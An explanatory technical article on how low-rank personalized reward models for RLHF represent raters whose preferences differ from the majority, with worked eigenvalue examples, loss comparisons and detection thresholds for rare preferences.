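# How low-rank reward models treat raters with minority preferences

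## How a few shared reward functions describe many raters

Developers tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score any response, and further training shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Most reward models have one scoring function for everybody. A low-rank reward model has a handful of scoring functions and gives each person a different mixture of them, so two people can have different scores for the same response. This makes it possible to build a personal reward model from very little data per person, but some people may hold values that no mixture of these functions can express.

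### From one comparison to a reward function

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I move back home to look after my father?" and gets two responses, one formal and short, the other chatty and detailed. A rater, either a person or a simulated stand-in, judges which is better. Preference datasets consist of many such judgments, and some also record which rater made each one.

A language model turns the prompt x and the response y into an embedding, e(x,y), which is a list of d numbers. Texts with similar content and style tend to get similar lists. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) both take 4,096 numbers per response from an existing reward model whose parameters they leave unchanged. A reward function then gives each prompt and response a score, r(x,y). The simplest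 kind multiplies each number in the embedding by a coefficient and adds up the products. The coefficients form a vector of length d, and a particular rater's vector is called their reward direction.

Scores alone do not predict choices, because people waver. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

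Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Fitting a reward model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable.

A single reward function fitted to everyone's choices can at best match the average. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. The function matches this split by setting the two scores 0.04 apart, since σ(0.04) = 0.51, so raters look nearly indifferent even if every one of them felt strongly. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give the same example with a formal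 and a casual response, where the opposing preferences cancel out and the result suits neither group. A chatbot that relies on such scores can always give the majority's response and displease 49% of people, or it can alternate and displease everyone about half the time. If the system can identify who is asking, it can please everyone.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that with more than two responses, a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks them by Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give each response any score. For example, 100 raters might compare a formal, a neutral and a chatty response. Forty rank them in that order, 40 rank them in the reverse order, and 20 put the neutral one first and split evenly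 on the other two. The neutral response then wins 60% of the time against the two alternatives, and the formal and chatty ones each win 45%. The reward therefore ranks the neutral response above the two polarizing ones, even though only a fifth of raters like it best.

### The low-rank model

A low-rank model gives every rater a reward function of their own but builds all of these functions from the same few parts. In the notation of Eldagla and colleagues, rater u's score for response y to prompt x is

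r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u

- e(x,y) is the embedding, a column of d numbers. The ᵀ turns the column into a row so that it can multiply what follows.
- V is a table with d rows and K columns. Each column is a direction in the embedding space and so defines one reward function. The K functions together are the shared basis, which all raters have in common, and K is the rank.
- w_u is a list of K numbers, the rater weights, which say how rater u mixes the shared functions.

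The product V w_u is rater u's reward direction in the model. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same, with r_u in place of r.

In a toy case with K = 2, the embedding has only three numbers, which measure how formal a response is, how detailed it is and how strongly it stresses family duty. (The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.) One shared function scores only formality and the other scores only detail. A formal, short response has the embedding (2, 0.5, 1), and a chatty, detailed one has (0.5, 2, 1). For a rater with weights (0.4, 1.2), who cares mostly about detail, the formal response scores 0.4 × 2 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.4 and the chatty one scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 2 = 2.6. From the difference of 1.2, the model predicts that this rater will pick the chatty response with probability 77%. For a rater with the weights swapped, (1.2, 0.4), it predicts the formal response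 with the same probability. Two weights per rater are therefore enough to reverse the prediction without changing V.

No choice of weights can bring family duty into the score here. The shared subspace is the set of reward directions that mixtures of the basis can produce, which in the toy case is the plane of directions whose third number is zero. Suppose a rater's true reward direction is (0.4, 0.3, 1.2). The closest direction in the plane is the projection, (0.4, 0.3, 0), and the part left over is the residual, (0, 0, 1.2). The true direction has length 1.3 and the residual has length 1.2, so the model misses most of what this person cares about. An off-subspace rater is one whose residual is a large part of their reward direction.

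The weights from an actual fit can differ from the geometric projection. If formal responses in the data also tend to stress duty, the fit will give this rater a high weight on formality as a proxy for duty. Predictions will then be accurate on pairs where the more formal response also stresses duty more, but wrong when the less formal one does.

If the weights can have any sign and size, the data can determine the subspace spanned by the columns of V and each rater's direction within it, but not the individual columns. Eldagla and colleagues point out that one can mix the columns using any invertible K × K matrix and undo the mixing in the weights without changing any score. The columns therefore shouldn't be read as a list of human values.

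### Why so few functions

The case for the model rests on how little data each rater provides. PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the output of 21 language models, contains an average of 5.7 conversations per rater, according to Lee and colleagues. In the version that Eldagla and colleagues use, the median rater has 15 comparisons set aside for testing. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) asked each of 28 volunteers for 15 comparisons and used them to personalize responses.

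Fifteen either-or answers from one rater are too few to determine 4,096 coefficients, because countless reward directions would fit all fifteen but predict different answers to a sixteenth question. With K = 8, the same answers are used to estimate only eight weights. The table V still contains 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, but these are fitted to the comparisons of all raters together. For 1,000 raters, separate reward directions would take about 4.1 million numbers, while the low-rank model takes about 41,000. Each new rater adds eight weights, which can be fitted with V held fixed. As Barreto and colleagues note, this is ordinary logistic regression and works with a few dozen examples.

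Recommender systems have long filled in a large table of people and items by assuming that a few hidden factors explain most of it. Bose and colleagues present their method as an extension of that work. Nobody can list all possible prompts and responses as items, so the method uses functions of the embedding in place of the table's columns.

These methods depend on the assumption that people's reward directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. Raising K loosens this assumption but reduces the benefit of sharing functions. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many functions, the model can become a collection of separate reward models with little in common. In practice K is small. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) lists the default settings for three of the methods below: eight basis functions for LoRe, sixteen for PReF and two prototypes for PAL.

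### The main versions

The versions differ mostly in what they allow the rater weights to be and in how they find the shared part.

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, a restriction that matters for raters with unusual views, as the theory will show. In their experiments the shared functions are linear in a fixed embedding, exactly as in the formula above. (Their published accuracies need a correction, which belongs with the tests on human raters.)

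Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, lets the weights take any sign or size and uses a neural network for the base functions. Because the fit easily gets stuck in poor solutions, they first build a matrix of which response each rater preferred in each pair and apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the dominant patterns in a matrix. They then refine the result by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights. The decomposition needs many raters to have judged the same pairs. The raters in PRISM had not, so the researchers added judgments from language models that played the part of raters.

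The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues has the same form as PReF, and its weights are also unrestricted. They train the shared functions together with the underlying language model.

Version A of PAL (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each rater an ideal point and assumes the rater prefers responses closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, again with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the model cannot exactly represent a rater whose ideal point falls outside the region the prototypes enclose. Version B replaces the distance with an inner product and lets the ideal depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this makes version B a special case of the shared-basis form.

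Eldagla and colleagues split each rater's weights into a common part and a personal deviation, w_u = w̄ + δ_u, with no restriction on sign. The common part gives the population direction, V w̄, which is a single reward direction fitted to all raters together. Setting every δ_u to zero shows how much the personal deviations contribute.

### Four kinds of rater

Raters can disagree with the majority for quite different reasons, and a low-rank model works well for some of these cases and badly for others. The question about the father can illustrate each case.

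Some raters have the opposite preference to the majority on a shared direction. For example, when two responses give the same advice, one in four paragraphs and the other in two sentences, most raters choose the long one, but a rater in this minority chooses the short one. In the toy model, a negative weight on detail captures this preference perfectly, however rare it is. Even K = 1 is enough if weights can be negative. LoRe's restriction rules out negative weights, so a model with that restriction can express the preference only if the basis also contains a function that rewards brevity.

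An off-subspace rater disagrees with others about something the basis leaves out. For example, two responses might match in formality and detail, but the first calls caring for a parent an obligation and the second advises putting one's career first. A rater with the reward direction (0.4, 0.3, 1.2) gives duty a weight of 1.2. If the first response scores 2 higher on duty, its true reward is 2.4 higher, and this rater picks it 92% of the time. The toy model gives both responses the same score whatever the rater's weights, so it predicts 50%. More comparisons from the same rater would not improve this prediction while V stays fixed.

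A rater in a demographic minority can have common preferences. For example, a rater from a country with three participants in the dataset may choose the long response over the short one, as nearly everybody else does. The formula does not include nationality, age or religion, so the model fits this rater as well as it fits others with the same taste. Off-subspace raters, likewise, need not share any demographic trait. Bose and colleagues object to methods that sort people into demographic categories in advance, because people within a category differ.

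A low-rank reward model can miss a preference that few raters hold, whether or not those raters share a demographic trait. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters judge by family duty, and every rater supplies 15 comparisons. With two shared reward functions (K = 2), the model can't represent duty if formality and detail explain more of the other choices. With K = 3 it can, but the third function will learn duty only if the group's 300 comparisons, out of 15,000, stand out from accidental patterns in the rest. Having too few functions to represent a preference and too few raters to learn it from are separate obstacles, and a rater can face both.

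Lastly, some raters answer inconsistently. Given the pair about obligation and career, such a rater might pick the first response on Monday and the second on Thursday. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They could still have real preferences, since someone who picks one response with probability 80% on each occasion would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish answers that reflect no opinion from preferences that people construct on the spot and that shift with the wording or context. They want researchers to separate both from genuine disagreement before deciding how to combine answers.

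*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes a model of rater inconsistency that multiplies the gap between two items' scores by a reliability factor for each rater. The probability that rater u prefers item i to item j is then σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)), where s_i and s_j are the items' scores and γ_u is the reliability factor. As γ_u approaches zero, the rater's choices approach coin tosses. In a low-rank model with unrestricted weights, shrinking all of a rater's weights has the same effect as shrinking γ_u. If the basis captures nothing of what an off-subspace rater cares about, the best fit gives that rater weights near zero and predictions near 50%, just as it does for someone who answers at random.

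Asking raters to compare the same responses again can distinguish a rater who cares about duty from one who chooses at random. The first will mostly pick the same response both times, while the second will do so only half the time. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistent disagreement may come from the wording of the task rather than from values. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently disagree with raters who take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

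## Theory: whose preferences the best small basis leaves out

If raters' reward directions span more than K dimensions, K shared functions cannot fit every rater, however much data there is. Linear algebra shows which preferences the best-fitting basis leaves out.

Most published guarantees assume that this case doesn't occur. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) assumes "realizability", meaning that every person's true reward is some mixture of the shared functions. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, assumes the same and shows that fast learning then requires raters varied enough that their weights cover every direction that could change which response is best. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) studies the wider problem of learning many related prediction tasks together. It allows tasks outside the shared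 subspace and calls them outliers. If the outliers can be anything, there is no guarantee for them. If each one still follows a linear rule, a separate fit to its own data can recover that rule, but this helps little when a rater has given 15 comparisons and the fit must estimate 4,096 coefficients.

### The subspace with the least squared error

Suppose we know every rater's true reward direction, b_u for rater u, from unlimited comparisons. (Finite data add a separate obstacle, discussed next.) A natural measure of a subspace's misfit is the squared length of the residual, the part of b_u outside the subspace, averaged over raters. We can then derive the best K-dimensional subspace in four steps.

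1. A rater's projection and residual are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of b_u. That total is fixed, so the subspace with the smallest residuals is the one with the largest projections.
2. If v₁, …, v_K are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the squared length of rater u's projection is (v₁ᵀb_u)² + … + (v_Kᵀb_u)².
3. Averaged over N raters, this becomes v₁ᵀMv₁ + … + v_KᵀMv_K, where M = (1/N) Σ b_u b_uᵀ is the raters' second-moment matrix.
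4. The eigenvectors of M are the directions that M stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. The sum in step 3 is largest when v₁, …, v_K are the eigenvectors with the K largest eigenvalues. The average squared error that remains is the sum of all the other eigenvalues.

This is the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, applied to a table with one row per rater. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data, uses the same calculation but usually subtracts the average first.

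The eigenvalues have a simple form when preferences are unrelated to one another. Suppose a share p of raters hold a preference of strength s along a unit vector a, some for it and some against, and that a rater's position on a tells us nothing about their position on anything else. Each of these raters adds s² times aaᵀ to the sum and everyone else adds nothing, so a is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue p·s². Preferences are therefore ranked for inclusion in the basis by p·s², and doubling a preference's strength has the same effect as quadrupling the number of raters who hold it. Because squaring removes the sign, a question on which the group is evenly split counts as much as one on which it is unanimous.

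*The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) gives an example with s = 1. All but one of the T tasks lie on one axis, and the remaining task lies on a second. The eigenvalues are 1 − 1/T for the first axis and 1/T for the second, so with 1,000 tasks the second axis has an eigenvalue of 0.001.

Preferences that all raters share also take up basis functions, because M includes the average. If every rater values helpfulness with strength 3, that direction has an eigenvalue of 9 and will normally occupy one of the K functions, leaving K − 1 for everything on which raters differ.

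A group can lose out even if it isn't small. Suppose half of 100 raters differ only over length, with strength 1, while the other half consists of ten groups of five, each caring about a different, unrelated thing, also with strength 1. Length has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and each of the ten others has 0.05. A basis of eight functions fits the first half perfectly but leaves out 15 raters from the second. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in photographs in *The Price of Fair PCA*, where PCA reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's, even when women and men were sampled equally.

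### An example with 100 raters

This example uses an invented population of 100 raters. Axis 1 is detail and axis 2 is family duty, as in the question about the father. Fifty raters are at +1 on detail and 50 are at −1. Ninety are at 0 on duty, five are at +2.5 and five are at −2.5. Of the ten who care about duty, six like detail and four dislike it. Both subgroups split evenly on duty, so the two preferences are uncorrelated.

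The second-moment matrix has 1 and 0.625 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

- Detail: p = 1 and s = 1, so the eigenvalue is 1.
- Duty: p = 0.1 and s = 2.5, so the eigenvalue is 0.1 × 6.25 = 0.625.

With K = 1, the best basis scores only detail and leaves out duty. The ten raters care 2.5 times as much about duty as about detail, but there are too few of them. For duty to replace detail, their share would have to exceed 1/6.25 = 16% at the same strength of preference, or the strength of their preference for duty would have to exceed √10 (about 3.2) at the same share. The switch is abrupt, since the two axes tie with 16 such raters, and with 17 the single function scores only duty and is useless for the other 83.

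### From geometry to wrong predictions

How often the model picks the wrong response for a rater depends on the angle φ between the rater's reward direction and its projection, and on which comparisons the rater faces. The length of the residual does not directly measure this error rate.

Write Δ for the difference between two responses' embeddings. The rater truly prefers the first response when Δᵀb is positive, and the model picks it when the product of Δ with the projection is positive. Suppose comparisons are evenly spread, so that Δ is equally likely to point in any direction. Only the part of Δ in the plane of the two vectors matters. As that part turns through a full circle, the rater's preference flips at two opposite points, and the model's prediction flips at two points an angle φ further round. They disagree on the two arcs in between, which make up 2φ of the 2π in a full circle.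 So

agreement rate = 1 − φ/π

with φ in radians. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) relies on the same symmetry argument in a different learning problem. The formula counts agreement with what the rater truly prefers and leaves wavering aside. An angle of 30°, where the residual is half as long as the reward direction, gives 83%, and a right angle gives 50%.

In the example, ninety raters lie exactly on axis 1, so the model's choices always match theirs. Each of the other ten has a direction such as (1, 2.5), whose projection is (1, 0). The angle between the direction and its projection is 68°, so the agreement rate is 1 − 68/180, or about 62%. The average across all 100 raters is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 62%, or about 96%.

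An average like that gives a developer little reason to add a second function, although doing so would raise the ten from 62% to 100%. With only one such rater in 100, the average would be 99.6%. The usual ways of choosing K have this weakness. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on PRISM, with their added simulated judgments, using more than six functions brought little improvement. The eigenvalues of the training data also levelled off at roughly six, and Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using that bend to choose K. By the p·s² rule, the directions beyond the bend are held by few raters or held weakly, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the eigenvalues alone.

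When two responses tie on everything the basis measures, the model is indifferent between them, but when they differ on a measured axis, it can be confidently wrong about the ten. For example, the rater at (1, 2.5) likes detail and cares about duty. If one response is much more detailed but puts career first, and the other is brief and stresses duty, then Δ might be (3, −2). The rater's true score gap is then 3 × 1 − 2 × 2.5 = −2, so they have a 12% chance of choosing the detailed response. The projection's gap is +3, so the model puts that chance at 95%.

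A weight fitted to this rater's choices would be smaller than the projection's and give less confident predictions. If the differences on the two axes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the effect of duty acts as random noise in a model that scores only detail. Under an approximation that Lee and colleagues use in their loss function, the best weight on detail is then about 0.54 instead of 1. The prediction for the detailed response falls to 83%, which is still confident and wrong. The model would give the same weight to someone who cared only about detail but often chose at random.

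In real comparisons, responses differ more on some attributes than on others. Suppose they typically differ only 0.4 times as much on duty as on detail. The ten then seem better served, with an agreement rate of 75%, because duty decides fewer of their choices. But if the fit minimizes squared error in scores, duty's eigenvalue is also multiplied by 0.4², which lowers it from 0.625 to 0.1. A dataset with few prompts about family thus weakens the case for including a function that scores duty. It also makes most of the damage from omitting that function hard to detect, though the damage still occurs when users ask about their families.

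The two preferences might also be related. If the ten consisted of five raters at (1, 2.5) and five at (−1, −2.5), everyone who favoured duty would also like detail. M would then have 0.25 off the diagonal and eigenvalues of 1.125 and 0.5, and the best single direction would tilt 27° from detail towards duty. Agreement would rise from 62% to 77% among the ten but fall from 100% to 85% among the ninety, lowering the average from 96% to 84%. The squared error would still drop from 0.625 to 0.5, because squaring gives extra weight to the large errors that come from the ten's strong preferences, and reducing those outweighs adding many small errors among the ninety.

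### Logistic loss: strong feelings count for less

All the reward models described so far minimize the logistic loss rather than squared error in this sense. The logistic loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so minimizing the total loss maximizes the probability of the recorded choices.

When two responses differ by 1 on a single axis and not at all on the others, a model without that axis predicts 50%, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per comparison. A model with the correct strength s for that axis predicts σ(s) and has a smaller loss, which never reaches zero because raters are not fully consistent. Including the axis therefore reduces the loss by 0.11 for s = 1 and by 0.42 for s = 2.5. The reduction can never exceed 0.69, however strong a rater's preference is.

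| Strength s | Influence per rater, squared error | Influence per rater, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.2 |

Both columns give influence relative to a rater with strength 1. For weak preferences, the gain is close to s²/8, so the p·s² rule still holds. Beyond a strength of about 5, a stronger preference adds almost no influence, because the rater already picks one side 99% of the time.

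This makes things worse for the ten. Summed over raters, the gain is 100 × 0.111 = 11.1 for detail and 10 × 0.42 = 4.2 for duty, so duty's gain falls from 62.5% of detail's under squared error to 38%. Under squared error, the single function would have represented duty if the ten's preference had a strength above 3.2. Under logistic loss, it represents detail however strong their preference is, because ten raters can contribute at most 6.9, which is less than 11.1. The same limit prevents a handful of people with extreme views from taking over the basis.

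Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, trace a related problem to the way choices reflect the strength of a preference. If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with its value to the rater, counting choices would identify the response with the highest average value, but the actual curve flattens out. They prove that when each person supplies only one comparison, no method that gives everybody the same policy can guarantee the best average. In the worst case, if a person's scores can differ by up to 5, the best achievable average is about 2.5 times what such a method delivers. They note that many repeated answers from the same person would reveal how strongly that person feels. Unlimited data would therefore remove the uncertainty about strength, but a low-rank fit with logistic loss would still give strong feelings little extra influence.

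### Counting raters or counting comparisons

The share p also depends on how the loss weights raters. Bose et al. average the loss within each rater before summing across raters, and Lee et al. also average by rater first, so in both p is a share of people. Eldagla et al. and Shenfeld et al. pool all comparisons, so p is a share of the data. The two shares can differ considerably because some raters make more comparisons than others, from 8 to 32 each in Eldagla et al.'s PRISM test set.

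In the example, suppose the ten supply 30 comparisons each and the ninety supply 15. The ten are still 10% of the people but now provide 300 of 1,650 comparisons, or 18%. With squared error and pooled comparisons, duty's eigenvalue becomes 300/1,650 × 6.25 ≈ 1.14, which is above detail's 1. The single function switches to duty, and predictions for the ninety become no better than chance. If the ten supplied only five comparisons each, their share would be under 4% and duty's eigenvalue about 0.22. Averaging within raters first removes the dependence on how many comparisons each rater supplies, but a small group still gets only a small share of the weight.

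### Weights that must average

So far, rater weights could take any sign and size. LoRe requires them to be non-negative and sum to one, and Lee and colleagues keep this restriction. A rater's reward function is then a weighted average of the shared functions. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the shared functions, which is a point for one function, a line segment for two and a triangle for three. The shared subspace, or span, is much larger because it extends without limit in every direction the functions define.

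With one function, the restriction leaves no room for personal differences at all. In the example with 100 raters, half want more detail and half want less, so the best single point is zero and every prediction is 50%. Eldagla and colleagues saw this happen with 60 simulated raters who often disagreed. At K = 1, LoRe was right on 51% of held-out comparisons, while their own model, which allows negative weights, was right on 89%. A second function brought LoRe to 89% as well. Their explanation is that a function v and its opposite −v, mixed with non-negative weights, do the work of a single function with weights of either sign. (Weights that sum to one can only produce multiples of v between −1 and 1, but the fit can make v longer.)

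The 100 raters need one extra function at each stage. Two restricted functions form a segment, which can run along the detail axis and fit the ninety raters. Three form a triangle, which can enclose all 100. In general, K restricted functions can enclose any population that varies along K − 1 axes, if the fit can place the functions far enough out. LoRe's default of eight functions therefore covers at most seven axes of disagreement.

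Restricted weights don't need the extra function if everyone shares a preference. Suppose all raters value helpfulness with strength 3, while their preferences for detail range from −1 to +1. Unrestricted weights need two functions, one for each axis. Restricted weights also need only two, (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number is helpfulness and the second is detail. Every weighted average of the two keeps helpfulness at 3. The restriction therefore suits raters who agree on their main preference and differ moderately on the rest. It also makes the individual functions easier to identify, because it rules out most ways of remixing them.

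The restriction does fail people with more extreme versions of familiar preferences. Suppose a new rater has the reward direction (3, 2). It lies inside the shared subspace, so unrestricted weights of 1.5 and −0.5 reproduce it exactly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) uses the same mixture of two rewards as a simple example of a point outside their convex hull. The closest a restricted model can get is (3, 1). If one response is 1 lower than another on helpfulness and 2 higher on detail, the rater's score gap is −3 + 4 = 1, so the rater has a 73% chance of choosing the first response. The restricted model's gap is −3 + 2 = −1, so it predicts 27%.

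As with an off-subspace rater, more comparisons would not help while the shared functions stay fixed. Refitting could move the functions further apart, although LoRe's released code has an optional penalty that counteracts this by pulling them all towards one fixed direction. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses a given set of reward functions that cannot change. Its method starts with one language model for each function, infers a person's non-negative weights from pairwise choices and merges the models in those proportions. A person whose reward function lies outside the convex hull of the given ones therefore stays outside it.

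## Theory: why a rare preference is hard to tell from noise

The calculations so far assume that every rater's reward direction is known. In practice, a developer has only a few answers from each rater, and chance creates patterns in them that resemble shared preferences. A preference that few raters hold can have too little effect on the data to stand out from these patterns, and a rater who holds it can have fitted weights similar to those of someone who answers at random.

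### A threshold for weak directions

Suppose we have an estimate of each rater's reward direction, equal to the true direction plus random error with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. If nobody had any preferences, every true eigenvalue would be σ², but the measured eigenvalues would spread out by chance. With d = 50, N = 1,000 raters and σ² = 2, the largest would be about 3.0. A preference that a share p of raters hold with strength s raises the true eigenvalue along its direction to σ² + p·s². Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that in very large samples this produces a separate top eigenvalue only if

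p·s² > σ²√(d/N)

Their proof covers complex-valued data. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2016) credits Baik and Silverstein with the result for real-valued data.

Below the threshold, the top directions that PCA finds are unrelated to the preference. Above it, one of them points partly the right way. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, give the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none:

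cos² = (1 − γ/q²) / (1 + γ/q), where γ = d/N and q = p·s²/σ²

In the earlier example, detail has strength 1 for everybody, and family duty has strength 2.5 for a small group. If the example is scaled up to 1,000 raters in 50 dimensions, the threshold is 2 × √0.05 ≈ 0.447, so the group must make up more than 0.447/6.25, or about 7%, of the raters. For a group of 10%, q is 0.3125 and the squared cosine is 0.488/1.16 ≈ 0.42.

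| Share who care about duty | p·s² | Squared cosine for duty | Agreement rate in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.31 | 0 | 60% |
| 8% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 74% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.81 | 85% |

The last column assumes two shared functions and the best possible weights for each rater. If the reward directions were exact, every row in that column would be 100%. The noise also makes the estimated detail direction less accurate, so the model agrees with the raters who care only about detail 83% of the time.

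In some versions of the problem, no method can find the group of 5% if PCA can't. In others, Perry and colleagues show that very slow procedures succeed below the threshold, but no known fast algorithm does. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) covers a related model whose signal is much like a small group, in that most entries are zero and the rest are +1 or −1. No test that uses only the eigenvalues works below the threshold, but if fewer than about 5.4% of the entries are non-zero, exhaustive search can detect the signal somewhat below it. With 1,000 raters, such a search would have to consider about 10⁸⁵ possible groups of 50.

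### From noisy directions to pairwise answers

Preference datasets contain choices between pairs, not estimates of complete reward directions, so it isn't obvious how large σ² should be. One can estimate it roughly by subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's in each comparison, doubling the result, and averaging over a rater's n comparisons. If embedding differences have variance 1 in every dimension and preferences are weak, this average equals the true reward direction plus noise with a variance of about 4/n. So σ² = 2 corresponds to only two comparisons per rater, and with 15 comparisons σ² is about 0.27.

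Strong preferences look weaker in such an average because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens. For the raters who care about duty, the method recovers only about half the strength of the preference. Allowing for both effects, with 15 comparisons from each of 1,000 raters, the group would be detectable in 50 dimensions if it made up at least about 4% of raters, but in 4,096 dimensions it would need to make up about 35%. Real embedding differences vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions is below 4,096.

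These percentages are rough guides, partly because reward models fit all choices jointly by maximum likelihood, which can extract more information than PCA applied to averages. In a related model, Perry and colleagues prove that PCA is never the best detector when the noise isn't Gaussian, and that transforming the data first improves it. The threshold theorem also describes the limit of many raters and many dimensions, so with 1,000 raters the change from undetectable to detectable is gradual. Geneticists nevertheless use the same threshold for discrete data. *Genetic Classification of Populations Using Supervised Learning* describes a program called SMARTPCA, whose developers conjecture that PCA can't detect population differences that fall below the threshold.

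Under this formula, doubling the number of comparisons per rater halves the threshold, while doubling the number of raters lowers it by only 29%. With a fixed budget of comparisons, it is therefore better to have fewer raters make more comparisons each, provided that the sample still includes enough members of the small group.

### How a poor fit comes to look like noise

Now suppose that the shared basis is fixed, and that a rater's reward direction has a projection of length m and a residual of length r. As in the earlier example of the rater at (1, 2.5), the residual acts as random noise in the fit. Medical statisticians know this problem from regressions that omit differences between hospitals. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give an approximation for how much the remaining coefficients shrink.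 For a rater with free weights, and embedding differences that are independent and normal with variance 1, the best logistic fit has a reward direction of length

m / √(1 + 0.346 r²)

If every rater's true reward direction has length 3, the fitted length is also 3 for a rater whose direction lies in the shared subspace. It falls to about 1.95 for a direction at 30° to the subspace, 0.82 at 60°, and zero at a right angle, the same as for someone who chose at random. Yet these raters are all equally consistent: if they judged the same pairs twice, each would give the same answer about 77% of the time. The model fitted to the rater at 60° predicts 56%.

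More data doesn't remove this shrinkage. *Making apples from oranges* gives an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 among patients who share another characteristic. That characteristic strongly affects the outcome but is unrelated to who gets the treatment. If a regression leaves it out, the treatment seems to multiply the odds by only about 1.6, however many patients take part.

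*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the effect to detect gaps in a robot's model of what people want. In one case, a person pushes a robot arm to keep cups close to the table, but the model has no term for distance to the table. The robot estimates the person's goal together with a parameter β, which is zero for someone who acts at random and large for someone who acts almost perfectly. If no goal in the model explains the pushes, the estimate of β is low. Bobu and colleagues take this as a sign of a gap because they expect people to act fairly close to optimally when the model is right. That inference is less safe for raters, who are often inconsistent. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a wrong goal may explain the pushes fairly well, so that the robot mistakes the gap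 for slight noise until it gets more varied input.

Small weights also reduce a rater's influence on the basis. In gradient-based training, each comparison changes V in proportion to the rater's current weights, so a rater whose weights are near zero hardly changes it. The model may then be slow to learn a function for duty, even if the data would support one.

LoRe requires each rater's weights to sum to one, so they can't all shrink to zero, even for a rater whose preferences lie outside the shared subspace. Suppose the shared functions weight helpfulness and detail by (3, 1) and (3, −1). A rater who cares only about duty still gets a weight of 3 on helpfulness. When one response is 1 point better on helpfulness and the two match on detail, the model predicts a 95% chance that this rater will choose the more helpful one, although helpfulness doesn't affect the rater's choice.

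### Task diversity

A new rater's weights are estimated from a few comparisons with V held fixed, so V must already contain what the new rater cares about. In multi-task learning theory, the condition for this is called task diversity. Each rater is one task, and the earlier raters' weights must together cover every direction a new rater might need.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, study N earlier raters with n comparisons each and a newcomer with m. (They write of tasks and samples.) For logistic regression with K shared linear functions, they bound the newcomer's prediction loss, in excess of the true model's, by roughly

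(1/ν) × (√(dK²/(nN)) + √(K/n)) + √(K/m)

The last term is the error from estimating K weights from the newcomer's own comparisons. Learning without the other raters would give an error of about √(d/m), which is much larger when d is large. The other terms come from errors in the shared basis and are divided by ν, the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the earlier raters' weights.

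If preferences are uncorrelated, ν is the smallest p·s² among the K shared directions. In the example, ν is 0.625 if 10% of raters care about duty. If only 1% do, ν falls to 0.0625 and the basis part of the bound becomes ten times as large. If nobody does, ν is zero and there is no guarantee because, as Tripuraneni and colleagues explain, when no training task depends on a direction, nothing in the data distinguishes the true direction from a spurious one.

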